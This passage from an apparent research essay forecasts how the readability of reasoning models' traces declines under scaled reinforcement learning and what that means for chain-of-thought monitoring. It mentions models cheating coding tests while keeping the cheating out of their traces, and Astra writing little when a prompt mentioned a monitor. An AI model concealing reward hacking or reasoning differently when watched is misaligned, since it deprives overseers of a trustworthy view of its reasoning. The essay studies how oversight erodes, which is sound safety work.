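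Five seeds per condition would make 20 runs. As in Soubki and colleagues' experiment, every condition should use the same training questions within each seed. If the share of unreadable traces varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of 1.9 points with five unrelated runs per condition. If matching the questions gives runs with the same seed a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.85 points.

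At every checkpoint, including step 0, the researchers would sample about 2,300 traces on the same held-out questions and have a judge model score them by position. The judge should come from an unrelated model family, and the condition and checkpoint should be hidden from it. People would check a sample of its scores and say what recurring words such as "watchers" refer to in early and late traces. Without this check on what words refer to, the study could miss the kind of drift Schoen expects.

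The researchers should compare the conditions at equal numbers of sampled tokens and again at equal accuracy. The fine-tuned control may stop improving early, so the accuracy comparison can only go as far as the control's best score. If the main condition and the control become equally hard to read within that range, outcome rewards are probably not the cause. If only the main condition becomes harder to read, and the visible-trace runs stay readable, the result would support Schoen's suspicion about readable frontier models.

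## Forecasting readability at much larger training scales

An experiment like that would show what causes readability to decline within the range of training it covered. A developer planning a run a hundred times larger also needs to know how the decline grows with more training, and there is very little published data on that. The closest sources are DeepSeek's language-share curve for a small model and OpenAI's findings on o3's vocabulary, which measure things too different to plot on the same graph.

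### How fast the dose is growing

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. They used their own recipe, ScaleRL, for one of the largest open runs.

| Run | Amount of reinforcement learning |
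|---|---|
| ProRL | About 16,000 GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 100,000 GPU-hours, at most 211 billion tokens |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 100,000 GPU-hours on newer chips, 7,400 steps |
| o3 | More than 10 times o1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Perhaps 10 trillion tokens |

If Redwood Research's rough guess in the last row is right, GPT-5.4 Thinking had at least 47 times as many tokens of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero.

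The computation used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing tenfold per generation for long unless total budgets grow as fast. Khatri and colleagues calculate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining. A run about 27 times larger would match the pretraining, and one a thousand times larger would use more than 37 times as much computation as the pretraining did. Some of the growth also goes into bigger models, which use more computation per token without getting more feedback.

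### Why reward can be extrapolated

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how a model's score on held-out mathematics problems rises with computation. They fitted this curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (M ÷ C)^B]

C is the computation used so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. M is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of computation. For example, with R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.60, M = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the score is 0.40 at 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 at 50,000 and 0.56 at 100,000.

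The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their 8-billion-parameter run, and the scores over the next 50,000 stayed close to the prediction. With a larger Llama 4 model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

Reward suits this kind of forecast because training pushes it up throughout and it can't go above 1. There were also many measurements, because every 100 steps the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times.

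Outcome training doesn't push readability in any set direction, so there is no reason to expect readability to follow the same curve. Even benchmark scores sometimes didn't follow it. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while scores on the held-out problems kept improving. Some recipes that looked better at small budgets also fell behind at large ones. The same could happen with readability, so a recipe chosen from a small trial might be the wrong one for a long run.

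Even for reward, a close fit is weak evidence about what happens far outside the measured range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted reward with both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of computation. Both had an average R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), although the S-shaped curve levels off and the line keeps rising. Predictions up to twice the computation were highly reliable in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

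Khatri and colleagues may already have the data for a readability curve. If they kept the attempts at the held-out problems from the 7,400-step run, they have about 74 sets of 16,000 traces each. If attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, each set would be as informative as 4,000 independent traces, well above the 2,300 needed to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%. The run is a useful test because its recipe had no KL penalty. But the recipe cut off very long traces with a fixed instruction to stop thinking, so it may have favoured terse ones.

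### Three curves through two points

Suppose a developer finds that 1% of a model's text is unreadable at dose 1 and 3% at dose 10, and wants a forecast for dose 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic, since at tenfold growth per generation dose 1,000 is only two generations beyond dose 10. At least three simple curves pass through both points:

- **A line in the logarithm of dose**, 1 + 2 × log₁₀(dose), adds two percentage points for every tenfold increase.
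- **A power law**, dose^0.477, triples the share for every tenfold increase.
- **A curve that levels off at 3.5%** closes four-fifths of the remaining gap to 3.5% for every tenfold increase.

| Dose | Line in log dose | Power law | Levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3.2 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 5% | 9% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 27% | 3.5% |

The best extra measurement would be at dose 100, from the same run continued under the same recipe. Distinguishing the line from the power law there would take about 280 traces, if the developer knew both curves exactly. A saved checkpoint from dose 3.2 would need no extra training, but the curves are so close at that dose that distinguishing them would take about 20,000 traces.

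Errors in the first two measurements grow as the forecasts extend to higher doses. If each measurement came from 2,300 independent traces, each marked readable or unreadable, the power law's forecast for dose 1,000 would range from about 9% to 79%, even if a power law were the right curve. The line's forecast for dose 100 would range from 3.5% to 6.5%, which almost includes the 3.4% forecast by the curve that levels off. With 10,000 traces at each of the first two doses, the line's range would narrow to between 4.3% and 5.7%. Collecting the extra traces requires no further training, and it would make the measurement at dose 100, which does, more useful.

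These ranges leave out differences between runs. None of the three curves allows for a habit that stays rare for thousands of steps and then spreads, as the word "wait" did in R1-Zero.

### Grounds for each forecast

Without a measurement at dose 100, a forecaster has to judge which pressures will dominate. If learning unfamiliar tasks causes drift, as Sullivan and Koller suspect from their three small models, readability should keep falling as long as developers keep adding tasks the model can barely do, and level off once the tasks become routine. ScaleRL drops any problem the model has solved at least 90% of the time, which leaves the harder ones, but a fixed set eventually runs out. Frontier developers have strong reasons to find new tasks, which favours the line or the power law over the curve that levels off.

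The evidence is better for pressure to save tokens, because researchers have seen length penalties damage traces. One framework for predicting such damage divides the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the trace. It predicts damage when text that earns the second part cannot also describe the computation that earns the first.

| Relation between the two parts | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
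|---|---|---|
| In conflict | The model can pass coding tests by cheating, but loses reward if its trace mentions cheating | Falls |
| Orthogonal | The model earns a bonus for writing its trace in capitals | None |
| Aligned | The model earns a bonus for sound steps that lead to better answers | Rises |

The framework's developers tested it on two tasks, inserting backdoors into code and tracking a series of coin flips. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin task, a length penalty created a conflict by forcing the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy.

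The framework predicts that a pure outcome reward won't damage traces, however long training runs, because no part of the reward depends on the trace. This prediction is only weakly reassuring because the framework assumes that traces start out transparent and stay so unless a reward makes them less so, which leaves out random drift and accidental reinforcement. Its tests also compared kinds of reward rather than lengths of training.

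The framework is more useful for forecasting the effects of a length penalty. The same penalty can be harmless on short tasks but damage readability on long ones. A model with room for 200 tokens can write out the results of ten coin flips in full, but with 100 flips it has only two tokens for each and must abbreviate the results or keep track of them without writing them down. If tasks grow faster than the length developers allow, readability could decline faster late in training than early on.

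Selection by developers pushes in the other direction, as it did between R1-Zero and R1. A developer that measures readability can discard a run, return to an earlier checkpoint or filter the traces used to train the next model. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter wonders why laboratories don't filter traces for legibility before training on them. Someone replies with a guess that they do some light filtering and are wary of doing more.

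Filtering matters because retraining on earlier traces can carry a decline in readability from one model to the next. Suppose each model starts with the same share of unreadable traces as its training data, and reinforcement learning adds two percentage points. If the first model starts at 1%, the first four models end at 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. If the developer removes three-quarters of the unreadable traces before each retraining, they end at 3%, 2.8%, 2.7% and 2.7%. Reinforcement learning adds the same amount in both cases, so filtering can determine whether the share of unreadable traces keeps rising across a series of models or levels off.

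Because of these pressures, a forecast made for one laboratory is unreliable for another, even if both use the same amount of reinforcement learning. A laboratory that penalizes length and reuses its traces without filtering them has good reason to expect readability to keep declining. One that does neither has much weaker reason to expect this, and could reasonably plan for a small decline while checking for a larger one.

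### Published expectations

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-governmental organizations. They identified more than twenty ways oversight of AI could degrade, and concluded that its present foundations are likely to erode unless developers intervene. In a summary of the report, Taylor describes the reasoning trace as the most informative signal monitors now have, but says it is under significant pressure.

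In the report, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a form of degradation reaches a stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. That deadline depends on what AI systems can do, so it can't be converted into an amount of training. The overall conclusion also covers far more than wording, including models that recognize tests and new kinds of memory that people can't read. The experts disagreed about how much models will come to use non-human concepts, which is the question closest to semantic drift.

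Taylor personally thinks people can currently catch models in most cases when they deliberately do bad things. The report recommends that risk assessments forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that a safety argument doesn't stop holding without anyone noticing. A developer relying on readable traces could apply this by stating in advance what share of unreadable text would invalidate its argument.

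Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, also expects trouble. *An Alien Mind* says the company can rely less and less on monitoring traces, and gives three reasons. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing any. Garbled text from long outcome training is not among these reasons, although supervising the messages could indirectly affect how models word their reasoning.

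Wccftech's *In About A Year, We Might Lose The Ability To Detect* relays a much starker forecast from a report by the technology publication The Information. An unnamed OpenAI researcher expected the traces of most leading models to become illegible in around a year. Wccftech links this to a finding by Alibaba's Qwen team that about 20% of the words in a trace account for most of the reasoning. But the other 80% can still be readable, just as "the" and "of" are in an ordinary sentence. AISI's testers could still generally follow Astra's traces in September 2026.

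One participant in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours* agrees that some reasoning traces are strange but says the published examples are cherry-picked. That is a fair objection to any forecast based on excerpts. It is a weaker objection to AISI's assessment of Astra's wording, though that assessment includes no rate to extrapolate.

### Reasoning without text

Forecasts of readability may matter less if models write down less of their reasoning. According to Constantin, Astra already solves much harder mathematics without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found this extremely concerning.

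Pachocki attributes the trend partly to better pretraining, and a change in architecture could add to it. In *Astra*, Reece (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that the model Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. This allows more steps of computation between one written word and the next.

Suppose a calculation needs 10,000 sequential steps, and each layer performs one. A model with 100 layers has to write at least about 100 tokens to finish it. If the model goes through all its layers twice per token, the minimum falls to about 50. If it goes through them 100 times, it could do the whole calculation before writing a token.

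Current models seem to be much nearer the first of these looped designs than the second. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* reports Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in today's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That difference can't easily explain the jump AISI measured, from about 6 student-minutes of mathematics to 40, though a student's time is a poor measure of how many steps a model needs.

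That article is a Chinese translation of Raschka (2026), *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Raschka sees no evidence that looping made Astra harder to monitor, and thinks its traces are shorter because a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This plausibly explains the shorter traces, but not why Astra wrote so little when a prompt mentioned a monitor.

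The experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagree about whether architectures that reason mainly in internal states will replace those that reason in text. AISI warns that if they do, one of the strongest sources of oversight will disappear.

Readability scores would not reveal such a change. Suppose a model now writes down 95% of the steps a monitor needs, and 97% of what it writes is readable. The monitor can follow about 92% of the steps it needs. If a later model writes down only half of those steps, but all of them are readable, its readability score rises to 100% while the monitor can follow only 50%. A fall in the score could also be misleading. Once a model answers easy questions without a trace, the remaining traces come from harder questions, where the writing tends to be messier.

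Forecasts therefore need to cover how much reasoning models write down as well as how clearly they write it. Written reasoning is likely to disappear first from short problems. A task that would take a person several days requires far more steps than a 40-minute mathematics problem, and a model that reasons in text will probably still need to write down many of those steps. Developers should also measure readability in long tasks, where the readability of Astra's reasoning seemed to worsen.
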